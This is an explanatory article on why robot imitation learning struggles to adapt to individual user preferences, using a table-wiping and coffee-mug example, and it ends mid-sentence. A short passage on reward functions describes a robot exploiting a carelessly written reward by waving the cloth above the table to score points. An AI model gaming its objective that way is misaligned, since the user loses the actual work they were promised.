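# Why imitation learning struggles to adapt robots to individual preferences and to explain what they have learned

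## What does a robot learn by imitation, and what is a user preference?

Imitation learning trains robots from recordings of people doing a task. A person steers the robot through the task, usually by remote control, while a computer logs the sensor readings and the person's commands. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that gives similar commands in similar situations. Demonstrating a task is often easier than the main alternative, which is to write a mathematical function that defines doing the job well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that such functions are hard to design and that optimisation can exploit them in unwanted ways.

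The recordings show what people did but not why. As a result, when the robot works for a particular person, it is hard to get it to do the same job in a different way, and hard to find out what it learned from the recordings.

A household robot might wipe the kitchen table and carry a full mug of coffee to the far end, past an open laptop. One user, Marta, wants hard, quick wiping and does not mind if the mug passes a hand's width from the keyboard. Another, Joel, has an oiled table top that scratches, so he wants light pressure. He also wants the mug to move slowly and stay at least 30 cm from the laptop. Both users end up with a clean table and a coffee, but they prefer different pressure, speed and clearance.

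### Copying what people did

A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Today it is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions over one attempt at a task, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produced. For the mug, a demonstration might be twenty seconds of camera images and joint angles, each stored with the arm command the person gave at that instant. If Joel swings the arm left as it nears the laptop, the file records the leftward command but not his reason for it.

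The basic form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, treats these pairs as an ordinary prediction exercise. Training searches for the network weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrated pairs, $s$ is the state (in practice, the sensor readings), $a$ is the action the person took in that state, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. If the policy gives Joel's leftward swing a probability of 0.5, the pair contributes about −0.7 to the sum. At a probability of 0.05 it contributes about −3, so training pushes hardest on the demonstrated actions that still have a low probability under the policy. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) writes the same objective as a loss to minimise, with the sign flipped, and connects it to classification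 when the actions are discrete and to regression when they are continuous.

The objective follows from asking how probable a whole recorded trajectory is, and *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) sets out the derivation. Start with the probability of the opening state, $p_0(s_0)$. At each step, multiply by the policy's probability of the action taken, and then by $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability that the world moves to the next recorded state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

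$$\log p_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Only the middle term contains $\theta$. The other two are constant during training, so dropping them leaves the behaviour cloning objective.

This is convenient because nobody has to model friction or sloshing coffee. It also means that the score doesn't depend on an action's consequences. Whether the coffee reached Joel or spilled on the keyboard affects the sum only through the engineer's choice of which recordings to keep. Two policies that fit the recordings equally well get the same score, even if they would behave differently in a kitchen that nobody recorded.

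That last point matters because a robot encounters situations that its recordings don't cover. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe physical interaction as a closed loop in which each action changes the observations on which the next decision depends. Suppose the policy moves the mug a centimetre closer to the laptop than any demonstrator did. The camera image now differs slightly from everything in the training data, so the next command is a little worse, and the image after that differs even more. This is *distribution shift*, which Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. Small errors accumulate until the robot is in states that the demonstrator rarely or never visited. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van from human driving, noticed this problem in the late 1980s. A good driver hardly ever strays from the road, so the network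 had no examples of how to get back.

The standard remedy is DAgger. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the algorithm retrains on the enlarged dataset. After several rounds, the training data cover the states the robot actually reaches. DAgger is effective against drift, but each new label still gives only an action, without the reason for it. Distribution shift also matters for preferences. If no demonstrator ever kept the mug more than 20 cm from the laptop, then Joel, who wants 30 cm, is asking the robot to deliberately enter states that the demonstrations don't cover.

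### The models in current use

Most work on general-purpose robots now centres on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a network already trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that output robot actions as text tokens. Newer models usually predict a short run of future actions at once, called an action chunk, which reduces the build-up of errors.

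VLAs learn to move mostly by imitation. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the typical training method, in which the model learns to predict actions from a large collection of demonstrations, each with images, actions and an instruction naming the goal. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data behind π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours. They call supervised fine-tuning on the target robot the default way to adapt a VLA afterwards.

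One exception is RECAP, which adds the robot's own attempts and expert interventions to the demonstrations, and trains the policy with an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. On the hardest task its developers tried, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. But these results measure how well the robot gets the job done, and Marta and Joel already agree on that goal. Another exception is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in October 2026, which controls a robot arm by planning the task and writing control code.

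Without extra training, current VLAs mostly fail to act on a preference stated in the written instruction, such as a request from Joel for gentle wiping. The instructions in their training data name a goal, and a model can connect "gently" to a lighter touch only if something in its training made that connection.

### What counts as a preference

*LIBERO-PeRM*, a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), defines a preference narrowly, as a selection among the feasible trajectories that complete the requested task. A preference constrains how the robot reaches the goal without changing the goal. This allows separate scores for task success and *preference satisfaction*, meaning how well the behaviour met the stated wish. A robot that delivers Joel's coffee at speed, 5 cm from his laptop, does well on the first and badly on the second.

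Li and colleagues sort preferences into three kinds by the part of the execution they affect, and illustrate each with the task of putting a mug on a table.

| Kind | What it constrains | Example with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Physical properties of the trajectory | Keep away from one area of the table |
| Skill | How the robot carries out one step | Set the mug down with its handle facing outward |
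| User profile | Which object or place the robot chooses | The user likes to protect table surfaces, so the mug goes on a coaster |

The benchmark has 37 single preferences: 8 motion, 14 skill and 15 profile. The motion list includes speed and clearance from the running example, as "slow down" and "keep away from stove". It does not include pressure, although pressure would fit the definition of a motion preference. Among other criteria, every preference had to be expressible in words and measurable by an automatic test. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves out the user who cannot say how hard to wipe but recognises the right pressure on seeing it. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in a real household, giving an average of 8.35 out of 10, with motion preferences highest at 9.25. This small survey suggests that wishes like Joel's are ordinary.

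It can be unclear whether a user is expressing a preference or asking for a different task. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) uses simulated users in a simple delivery task, where the robot must carry an object through one of two gaps in a wall. User A wants the low gap and a low drop position. User B wants the high gap and a high drop position. User C also wants the high gap, but with a middle drop position and a slow speed. These all fit the definition of a preference above. User H wants a drop position just outside the goal zone, so a robot that obeys H fails the task. Under that definition, H has asked for a different task. Joel could do the same by asking for too little pressure, because below some point the cloth no longer cleans. Where that point lies depends on who decides what "clean" means.

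### Inferring what the actions were for

Copying is one thing to do with a demonstration. The other is to ask what the person was trying to achieve. The usual way to represent the answer is a *reward function*, which scores behaviour by how much a user values it. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, write it as $R(s, a, s')$, the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The robot then needs a policy that makes the total as large as possible:

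$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

Kroemer and colleagues split the reward for a task into a goal term minus a background cost shared by all tasks in a family. A user's preferences can be added as further terms, such as penalties for pressing above a certain force and for passing within 30 cm of a laptop. Marta and Joel then have the same goal term but different penalties.

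When Joel takes over Marta's robot, he may want it to keep more clearance from the laptop. Her policy maps images to arm commands, and no single number in it represents clearance, so changing the clearance requires new recordings unless the designers made the preference an input from the start. If the robot used a reward function instead, somebody could raise the laptop penalty and the robot would compute new behaviour.

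To work out which actions score well, the robot needs a model of its surroundings, a simulator or a good deal of trial and error. It may also exploit a carelessly written reward, as Gammelli and colleagues describe. If the function gives points for covering the table and subtracts them for pressure, the robot can score well by waving the cloth just above the surface. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward from demonstrations, while other methods ask the user which of two trajectories is better. Either approach can produce a reward that doesn't match what the user wants.

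Researchers use the term "imitation learning" differently. Gammelli and colleagues include both behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, as does *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). *Foundation Models for Decision Making* calls supervised learning from states to actions the common framing. From here on, "imitation learning" means training a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions directly, because this narrower sense is useful for comparing the two routes.

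### Two questions to ask of a trained policy

Almost any policy can adapt when the user's wishes change, given enough new data, so the main question is how much work the user has to do. The user might need to give a word, a number, a few corrections or a fresh set of demonstrations. For an ordinary household, demonstrations are the most work. *InterPReT* (2026), a study of how laypeople teach robots, cites earlier work in which an unfamiliar remote-control device alone made people four to seven times slower at a daily task.

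A useful explanation of what the policy has learned should let the user predict what the robot will do in a new case. Suppose Joel watches the robot carry the mug in a wide arc around his black laptop. The robot may be keeping liquids away from electronics, avoiding large dark objects, or repeating an arc that the demonstrators happened to follow on that table. Joel could test these possibilities by replacing the laptop with a white tablet, then with a black tray, then with nothing. If the robot is keeping liquids away from electronics, it will detour only around the tablet. If it is avoiding large dark objects, it will detour only around the tray. If it is repeating the demonstrators' arc, it will detour every time, even across an empty table. An explanation that doesn't help Joel choose between these possibilities tells him very little, even if it sounds sensible.

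He also needs to know what to correct. If the mug comes too close, the remedy could be a clearer instruction, a larger penalty or ten more recordings with the laptop in other places, depending on what went wrong. A true statement about the network's internal numbers does not help him unless it points to something he can change. *InterPReT* notes that laypeople do not necessarily know which demonstrations suit imitation learning, or when a policy is good enough to stop training. Watching the robot succeed a few times does not show which of Joel's three accounts is right, because they all predict the same success until somebody moves the laptop.

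## What happens when the demonstrators wanted different things?

Robot training sets usually pool recordings from many people. Some people wipe a table the way Marta likes it and others the way Joel does, and the recordings don't include each person's preference. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, point out that even experts may complete a task in different but equally good ways. A policy can therefore get contradictory training signals from a dataset with no bad demonstrations, and filtering for quality won't remove the conflict.

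### The best policy is a mixture

Let $z$ stand for a demonstrator's preference. In state $s$, people with preference $z$ choose actions according to their own policy, $\pi_z(a \mid s)$. Let $p(z \mid s)$ be the share of recorded moments in state $s$ that came from those people. Across the whole dataset, action $a$ then appears in state $s$ with frequency

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(z \mid s)\, \pi_z(a \mid s)$$

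Behaviour cloning searches for the policy $\pi$ that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. With plenty of data, that average for a single state is

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the recorded actions are, and the policy cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the recorded frequencies. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two match exactly. So the best possible policy is

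$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(z \mid s)\, \pi_z(a \mid s)$$

This policy imitates the demonstrators as a group, so it matches what Marta wants only in states where they all wanted the same thing she does. A larger network or more recordings from the same group would make the policy reproduce their mixture of behavior more accurately, but wouldn't adapt it to Marta.

The weights $p(z \mid s)$ depend on the number of recorded moments, not the number of people. If seven people wipe lightly for 40 seconds each and three people wipe hard for 20 seconds each, light wiping makes up 82% of the recorded time, though only 70% of the people prefer it. The weights also vary from state to state. If only cautious demonstrators ever carried the mug 30 cm from the laptop, the policy will act cautiously once the mug is there, regardless of who owns the robot.

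### Averaging the styles, or picking one by chance

Suppose 70% of demonstrators press with 2 newtons (N), 30% press with 8 N, and everyone contributes the same amount of data. How hard the robot then presses depends on the kind of policy it uses. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) distinguishes regression policies, which map each observation to a single action, from generative policies, which represent a distribution of possible actions.

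Engineers often train a regression policy to minimise squared error. For an applied force $f$, the average error is

$$0.7\,(f-2)^2 + 0.3\,(f-8)^2$$

The average squared error is lowest at $f = 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 8 = 3.8$ N, where it is 7.56, compared with 10.8 at 2 N and 25.2 at 8 N. No demonstrator used this force. It is nearly twice what Joel's side wanted and less than half of what Marta's side wanted. Minimizing absolute error would instead give the median, 2 N, and Marta's style would disappear completely.

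Averaging can also make the robot fail at the task. If half the demonstrators carry the mug around the left side of the laptop and half around the right, the average path goes over the keyboard.

Generative policies avoid this. Diffusion and flow models, the two most common kinds, start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several learned steps, so different random numbers can lead to different actions. *MARS Policy* (2026) shows a flow-based policy recovering the separate paths in a set of expert demonstrations. It also reports that some parts of a task need this variety more than others, so its policy adds noise only where variety matters. In the wiping example, people might all reach for the cloth in a similar way and differ only once the cloth touches the table.

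But the random numbers don't depend on who is in the kitchen. A perfect generative policy presses with 8 N, the force Marta wants, in about 30% of runs. Her chance of getting it three times in a row is under 3%.

The result is worse if the policy chooses a force several times within a wipe without remembering its previous choice. With ten independent choices, the chance that all ten agree is about $0.7^{10} + 0.3^{10}$, or 3%, so nearly every wipe would mix the two forces. Predicting long action chunks helps because the robot makes fewer choices. With two chunks per wipe, the force changes midway in 42% of wipes. A force sensor can also help. If it reads 8 N, the current state looks like the recordings of people who press hard, and the policy will tend to keep pressing hard.

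Success rates may not reveal any of this. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) compared regression with a flow model on a simulated box-closing task, with the rest of the system identical. Both succeeded often under the training conditions, though the flow model performed much better when the environment changed. A closed box counts as a success however the robot closed it. Similarly, a policy that presses with 3.8 N might clean the table every time and still satisfy neither Marta nor Joel.

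### What memory changes

An obvious repair for the switching is to let the policy see its own recent actions. The mixture keeps the same form, with the history $h$ of everything observed and done so far now determining the weights:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_z p(z \mid h)\, \pi_z(a \mid s)$$

In the training data, a demonstrator took the past actions in $h$, so they are evidence about what that demonstrator wanted. When the robot works alone, it took those actions itself, so they are not evidence about what a demonstrator wanted.

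Suppose that people who prefer light wiping press lightly on 90% of strokes, and people who prefer hard wiping do so on 10%. At the start, the policy gives a 70% probability to a light-wiping user. Its first stroke, drawn at random, happens to be light. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a light-wiping user to 95%, and a second light stroke raises it to over 99%. Marta, who prefers hard wiping, has said and done nothing in the meantime, yet the policy now gives less than a 1% probability to a user like her.

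Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats the choice as if the expert had made it, so it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

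The error lies in one factor of the calculation. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the usual update is

$$p(z \mid a, o) \propto p(z)\, \pi_z(a)\, p(o \mid z, a)$$

The factor $\pi_z(a)$ asks how likely a person with preference $z$ would have been to take that action. That is the right question about a demonstrator's action. For the robot's own action the factor has to go, which leaves

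$$p(z \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(z)\, p(o \mid z, a)$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the robot itself chose. The robot can still learn about Marta from what happens after a stroke, such as her asking for more pressure, but not from the stroke alone. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions."

They also tried both updates on a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out more often than the others. The usual update settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, while the corrected update found the best arm in all three. Six short runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar five-arm problem over a wide range of settings. Where learning from recordings failed, the policy picked an arm at random and kept pulling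 it, so it was right one time in five even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. A slight change in how noisy the feedback or the expert was could determine whether it failed. Failure was rarer with less reliable experts, because their actions are weaker evidence about the right arm, so the policy has less basis for treating its own first pull as correct.

Giving an imitation learner a memory of past steps can make it perform worse. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated running robots to reach a target speed that the expert knew and the learner did not. In one task, the learner could see only whether it was above or below the target. Giving behaviour cloning the last five steps lowered its performance. DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the robot itself reaches, did not show a similar drop.

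#### When interaction removes the problem

DAgger, introduced earlier as a remedy for drift, has a different use here because the labels come from a person who knows the preference. The robot might make two light strokes by chance, but Marta's label is still 8 N. Training on many such runs teaches the policy that its own strokes carry no information about the user.

Recordings alone can't provide this. If the policy tries a light stroke where the recorded person pressed hard, the recording doesn't show what that person would have done next. Switching to another recording that starts with a light stroke doesn't help, because it may come from someone with a different preference. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events.

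Interaction also fails if the robot receives no evidence of the preference while it acts. In the five-arm problem, feedback that is wrong half the time carries no information, so no method can find the right arm. Similarly, if Marta silently puts up with light wiping, the robot gets no information about what she prefers.

Early mistakes also have to be recoverable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the long-run shortfall of a DAgger-style learner is at most its remaining error multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from one mistake. For a policy trained only on recordings, their bound adds up all the errors since the start. If a wipe was too light for Marta, the robot can easily repeat it with more force, but it can't undo a scratch in Joel's table.

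The labels, too, must reflect the preference of the person the robot is serving. In the method that Ortega and colleagues describe, the expert sees the hidden variable, here that preference. If a company hires a pool of labellers who each correct the robot to their own taste, the labels will again mix different people's preferences.

The delusion does little harm when the robot's observations already reveal the preference. If every owner of an oiled table wants light pressure and the camera can detect the oil, the image is enough to determine the right pressure. Designers can get the same effect by supplying the preference as an input, for example as a style code.

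### When one style has more data

The 70/30 split matters even for a policy that could in principle represent both styles. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, divide a dataset into behaviours, where behaviour $i$ makes up a share $\rho_i$ of the recorded pairs. For a simple policy with one adjustable number $w$, they show that training gives

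$$w = \sum_i \rho_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the value that would fit behaviour $i$ alone. This is the same arithmetic that produced 3.8 N. For neural networks they give a bound instead. If training stops at an overall loss of $L$, the loss on behaviour $i$ can be as high as $L/\rho_i$. With $L = 0.03$, a behaviour with 70% of the data has a loss of at most about 0.04, while one with 30% could reach 0.1. The bound is a worst case, but it shows how a good overall score can hide a badly learned minority style.

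The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one task, it picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. The researchers then cut the demonstrations for one position to 9 and raised the other two to 27 each, which kept the total at 63. Success at the position with fewer demonstrations fell significantly, whichever position it was. In another task, the arm opened a drawer or moved a slider, depending on whether a light was on. Going from 15 demonstrations of each to 10 of one and 20 of the other also significantly reduced success on the rarer behaviour.

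The simplest remedy is to give each behaviour the same total weight. This worked about as well as collecting balanced data, except for blocks on the right, where a switch often got in the arm's way. Repeating the same few demonstrations of a hard behaviour can cause overfitting.

Parekh and colleagues propose a more careful version. For each behaviour, their method first searches for the dataset weighting that gives the lowest loss on that behaviour, by taking a training step, measuring the loss and adjusting the weights to reduce it. That lowest loss becomes the behaviour's target. The method then gives more weight to the behaviours whose losses are furthest above their targets.

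The targets matter most when some demonstrations are poor. With 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations of block picking, an earlier method called Re-Mix gave the poor ones 53% of the weight, while the new method gave them 6%. The new method succeeded significantly more often than Re-Mix for two of the three block positions. In the drawer and slider task, the differences between methods were not significant.

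Rebalancing can do much less for preferences. Parekh and colleagues assume that each behaviour belongs to its own set of states. For example, a block on the left looks different from a block on the right, so a good enough network can learn both motions without conflict. But Marta and Joel want different forces on what may be the same table with the same cloth. Equal weights would move the squared-error policy from 3.8 N to 5 N, which still suits neither of them. With a generative policy, equal weights would raise Marta's chance of a hard wipe to 50% and lower Joel's chance of a light one to 50%. Rebalancing also requires knowing which recordings belong to which behaviour, and nobody recorded the preferences.

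### Keeping the demonstrators apart

Researchers met this problem in one of the first large tests of behaviour cloning. In 1992, Claude Sammut and colleagues recorded three people flying the same flight plan 30 times each in a flight simulator, which produced about 90,000 events. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) explains that the team built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data because people can fly the same plan in different ways. To stay at a constant altitude, for example, a pilot can adjust the throttle or make regular small corrections with the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the plane up and down.

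*Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) reports that in the 1992 work, averaging the pilots' trajectories gave worse results than using a single one. It gives no figures for the comparison, but the mixture argument would predict this result.

Smoothing out variation can help when the data come from one person. Bain and Sammut describe a "clean-up effect", in which the learning algorithm discarded a pilot's slips and inconsistent corrections and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. The differences between pilots, by contrast, were differences in method, and each method worked.

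Some recent work on large robot models treats differences between people as noise. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied GO-1, a model trained on more than a million robot trajectories. They argue that differences in path reflect useful strategies and should be kept, while differences in speed mainly confuse training. Their method predicts the typical speed for each situation, then speeds up or slows down the recorded motion to bring it closer to that speed. Using this method in both pre-training and fine-tuning raised the average score on four tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from 2.5 times as much pre-training data. The score for pouring water rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

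That is a large benefit if the only goal is to finish the task. But Joel wants the mug to move slowly, and evening out the speeds removes the examples from which a policy could have learned to move slowly for Joel and quickly for Marta. Shi and colleagues accept that speed can matter for the task itself, and exclude activities such as ping-pong for that reason.

Using only one person's data, as the 1992 team did, keeps that person's style but wastes everyone else's recordings. As a compromise, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues in 2015 used a clustering algorithm to group similar demonstrators and trained a separate model for each group. Paleja and Gombolay (2019), in *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, object that each model is then trained on much less data, that people within a group still differ, and that a new user may fall between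 groups.

Training a separate model for each group quickly reduces the data available to each one. If 100 demonstrations are split 70/30 by pressure, the hard-wiping model has only 30 to learn everything from, including tasks both groups do the same way, such as finding the table and holding the cloth. Splitting by speed and clearance as well gives eight groups, averaging about 12 demonstrations each.

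Paleja and Gombolay keep one network for everyone and add an *embedding* for each person, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with the state. Training adjusts the shared weights and the embeddings together, so the weights can capture what people have in common while each embedding captures what is particular to one person. For a new person, the weights stay fixed and the embedding changes after each action the person takes. Early predictions can be very wrong, so one version uses an ordinary network until the embedding settles.

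In their 2020 paper, Paleja and Gombolay compared how well these approaches predicted players' actions in recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. The baseline was one ordinary network trained on all the players. Splitting the players into three clusters raised the prediction loss by 62% relative to this baseline. Adding an embedding to the ordinary network raised the loss by 1.6%, while using a network with memory but no embedding lowered it by 1%. Combining memory with an embedding worked best, lowering the loss by 13%. These results support sharing data over splitting it, though the gain from personalising was modest and the test involved no robot.

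The StarCraft test also avoids the self-delusion problem. The network only predicts while the player keeps playing, so every new action is evidence about that player. A robot that has taken over the wiping sees only its own strokes, so to fit an embedding to Marta this way, it would first need to watch her wipe the table or have her guide its arm.

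## Do a person's own demonstrations show what that person wants?

A policy that learns only from Marta's recordings isn't influenced by anyone else's preferences, and it will press about as hard as she pressed. That suits her only if the recordings show what she wants, and they might not for three reasons. She may want the robot to behave differently from how she does. Her recordings may fit several different wishes equally well. Or she may know exactly what she wants but be unable to steer a robot arm well enough to show it.

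### Drivers who don't want a car that drives like them

The best evidence that people may not want what they demonstrate comes from driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. On a later day, the students rode as passengers through six of those tasks, which the researchers had combined into four. They experienced each of the four in their own driving style, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's style. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the wobble caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering.

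The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in a turn. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task.

On each task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness scores of the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86. But 46 to 67% were wrong about which style was theirs, and the correlation between supposed and actual style was only 0.40. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

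The study tested only 15 students, twelve of them between 18 and 24, in a simulator without motion. Because they chose among only four styles, it can show that they preferred another style to their own, but not which style they would ideally want. The statistical test also treats about sixty choices from these 15 students as independent, so the evidence may be weaker than it appears. The preference for caution depended on the task. It was significant on two of the four, and when a slowing car forced a lane change, the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

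*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers secretly recorded how 32 people steered along a winding country road in a simulator with a moving platform, while a computer controlled the speed. The same people then rode along that road in four driving styles. Their average satisfaction out of 10 was 8.3 with a cautious style, 7.9 with a car that kept to the middle of the lane, 7.0 with a replay of their own steering and 5.7 with a sporty style. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay. But a replay repeats a driver's mistakes along with their style, and half the participants had never used a driving simulator, so mistakes may explain part of the lower score.

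Surveys find that the difference depends on trust. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to drive. The car's preferred speed was about 3 km/h lower. With trust in automated cars on a scale from 1 to 5, the fitted difference in km/h was

$$-9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust}$$

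People with the least trust therefore wanted the car to go nearly 8 km/h slower than they would drive, and people with the most trust wanted almost the same speed. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) reported a similar pattern in a survey of 352 people. Most wanted the car to drive like them, but less aggressively, while those who trusted the technology wanted it to match their driving. Both surveys relied on people's own descriptions of how they drive, and the students in the simulator often described their driving incorrectly.

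However, Haselberger and colleagues cite several studies in which people did prefer their own driving style. All of this work also concerns cars, and giving up control may partly explain why other studies found that people preferred a different style from their own. Basu and colleagues mention earlier findings that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Joel is in a similar position when a robot arm carries his coffee. He might carry the cup within 10 cm of his laptop himself, but still want the robot to keep it 30 cm away.

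If everyone wanted the same amount of extra caution from a robot, engineers could record a person's behavior and adjust the robot's by that amount. *MAVERIC* (2023) proposes a system that can drive more or less aggressively than the user does. The recordings don't show how large the adjustment should be, so somebody still has to choose it. The right size seems to vary with the person, the task and the person's trust in the machine.

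Inverse reinforcement learning from the same recordings has the same problem. If Joel always passes the laptop at 10 cm, the method will infer that he hardly minds that distance. Basu and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind on driving assumed that people want the car to drive the way they do.

### One recording, several explanations

Suppose Joel does want the robot to do as he does. He carries the mug across the table three times, always upright, slowly and 35 cm from the laptop. Each of these three features might or might not matter to him, so the recordings fit eight different combinations of preferences. He may have only wanted to avoid spilling, and the laptop happened to be out of the way, or he may have been protecting the laptop and moved slowly because he was new to the controls. With the laptop in its current place, both explanations lead to the same motion. If somebody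 moves it onto the direct route, a robot that learned the first explanation will go straight past it, while one that learned the second will go around.

Variation between recordings can be just as hard to interpret. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who keeps a coffee cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. Standard methods take the variation as a sign that distance doesn't matter. But the person may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about the laptop. In their model, the probability that a person produces trajectory $\tau$ is

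$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a reward feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product $\beta_i \theta_i$ affects the probability. If Joel values distance highly ($\theta_i = 5$) but pays it no attention ($\beta_i = 0$), the product is zero, as it would be if he didn't care about distance. Recording more demonstrations while he is just as distracted won't change that.

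Language can help a robot work out which of several possible preferences a demonstration reflects. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with language, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language. Demonstrations can also clarify ambiguous language. If a person says "stay away," a demonstration in which the arm bends around a laptop shows the robot what to avoid.

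### Policies that follow the wrong cue

A cloned policy contains no list of things that matter to the user, but training still determines which parts of its input affect its actions. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when those are the wrong parts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, without learning to respond to pedestrians. When the network drives, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which only happens once the car brakes, so it would drive better with the dashboard covered.

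They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted unseen expert moves better but played worse. They also report another team's results from a realistic driving simulation. Giving the policy the car's recent path improved its predictions, but the car then drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Self-delusion, described earlier, arises when a policy treats its own actions as evidence of a hidden preference. Causal confusion can occur without a hidden preference, even with a single demonstrator who always wants the same thing.

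Their remedy is to train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs. The algorithm then searches for the right subset, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards. Both methods need information beyond the recordings. In the case of Joel's clearance, Joel would have to answer the questions or score the runs himself.

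Real robots make similar mistakes. In an experiment from *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The training data had equal numbers of each pull, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. In tests with a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the success rate as 44%. It rose to 84% after the researchers identified the recordings behind the failures and rebalanced the data.

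*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and VLAs that barely respond to changes in the instruction. It notes some researchers blame distribution shift instead, but considers the problem unsolved under either name.

### What the person and the robot each pay attention to

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, offer a general account of these failures. A person doesn't act on everything they see. Joel acts on a summary, $\phi_H$, which might include the mug's tilt and its distance from his belongings. The robot acts on its own summary, $\phi_R$, of its own sensor readings. Copying Joel's actions works only if the robot can easily recover the things he was paying attention to from $\phi_R$. Bobu and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't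 expect this to happen by itself, and they propose a measure of how well the two summaries match:

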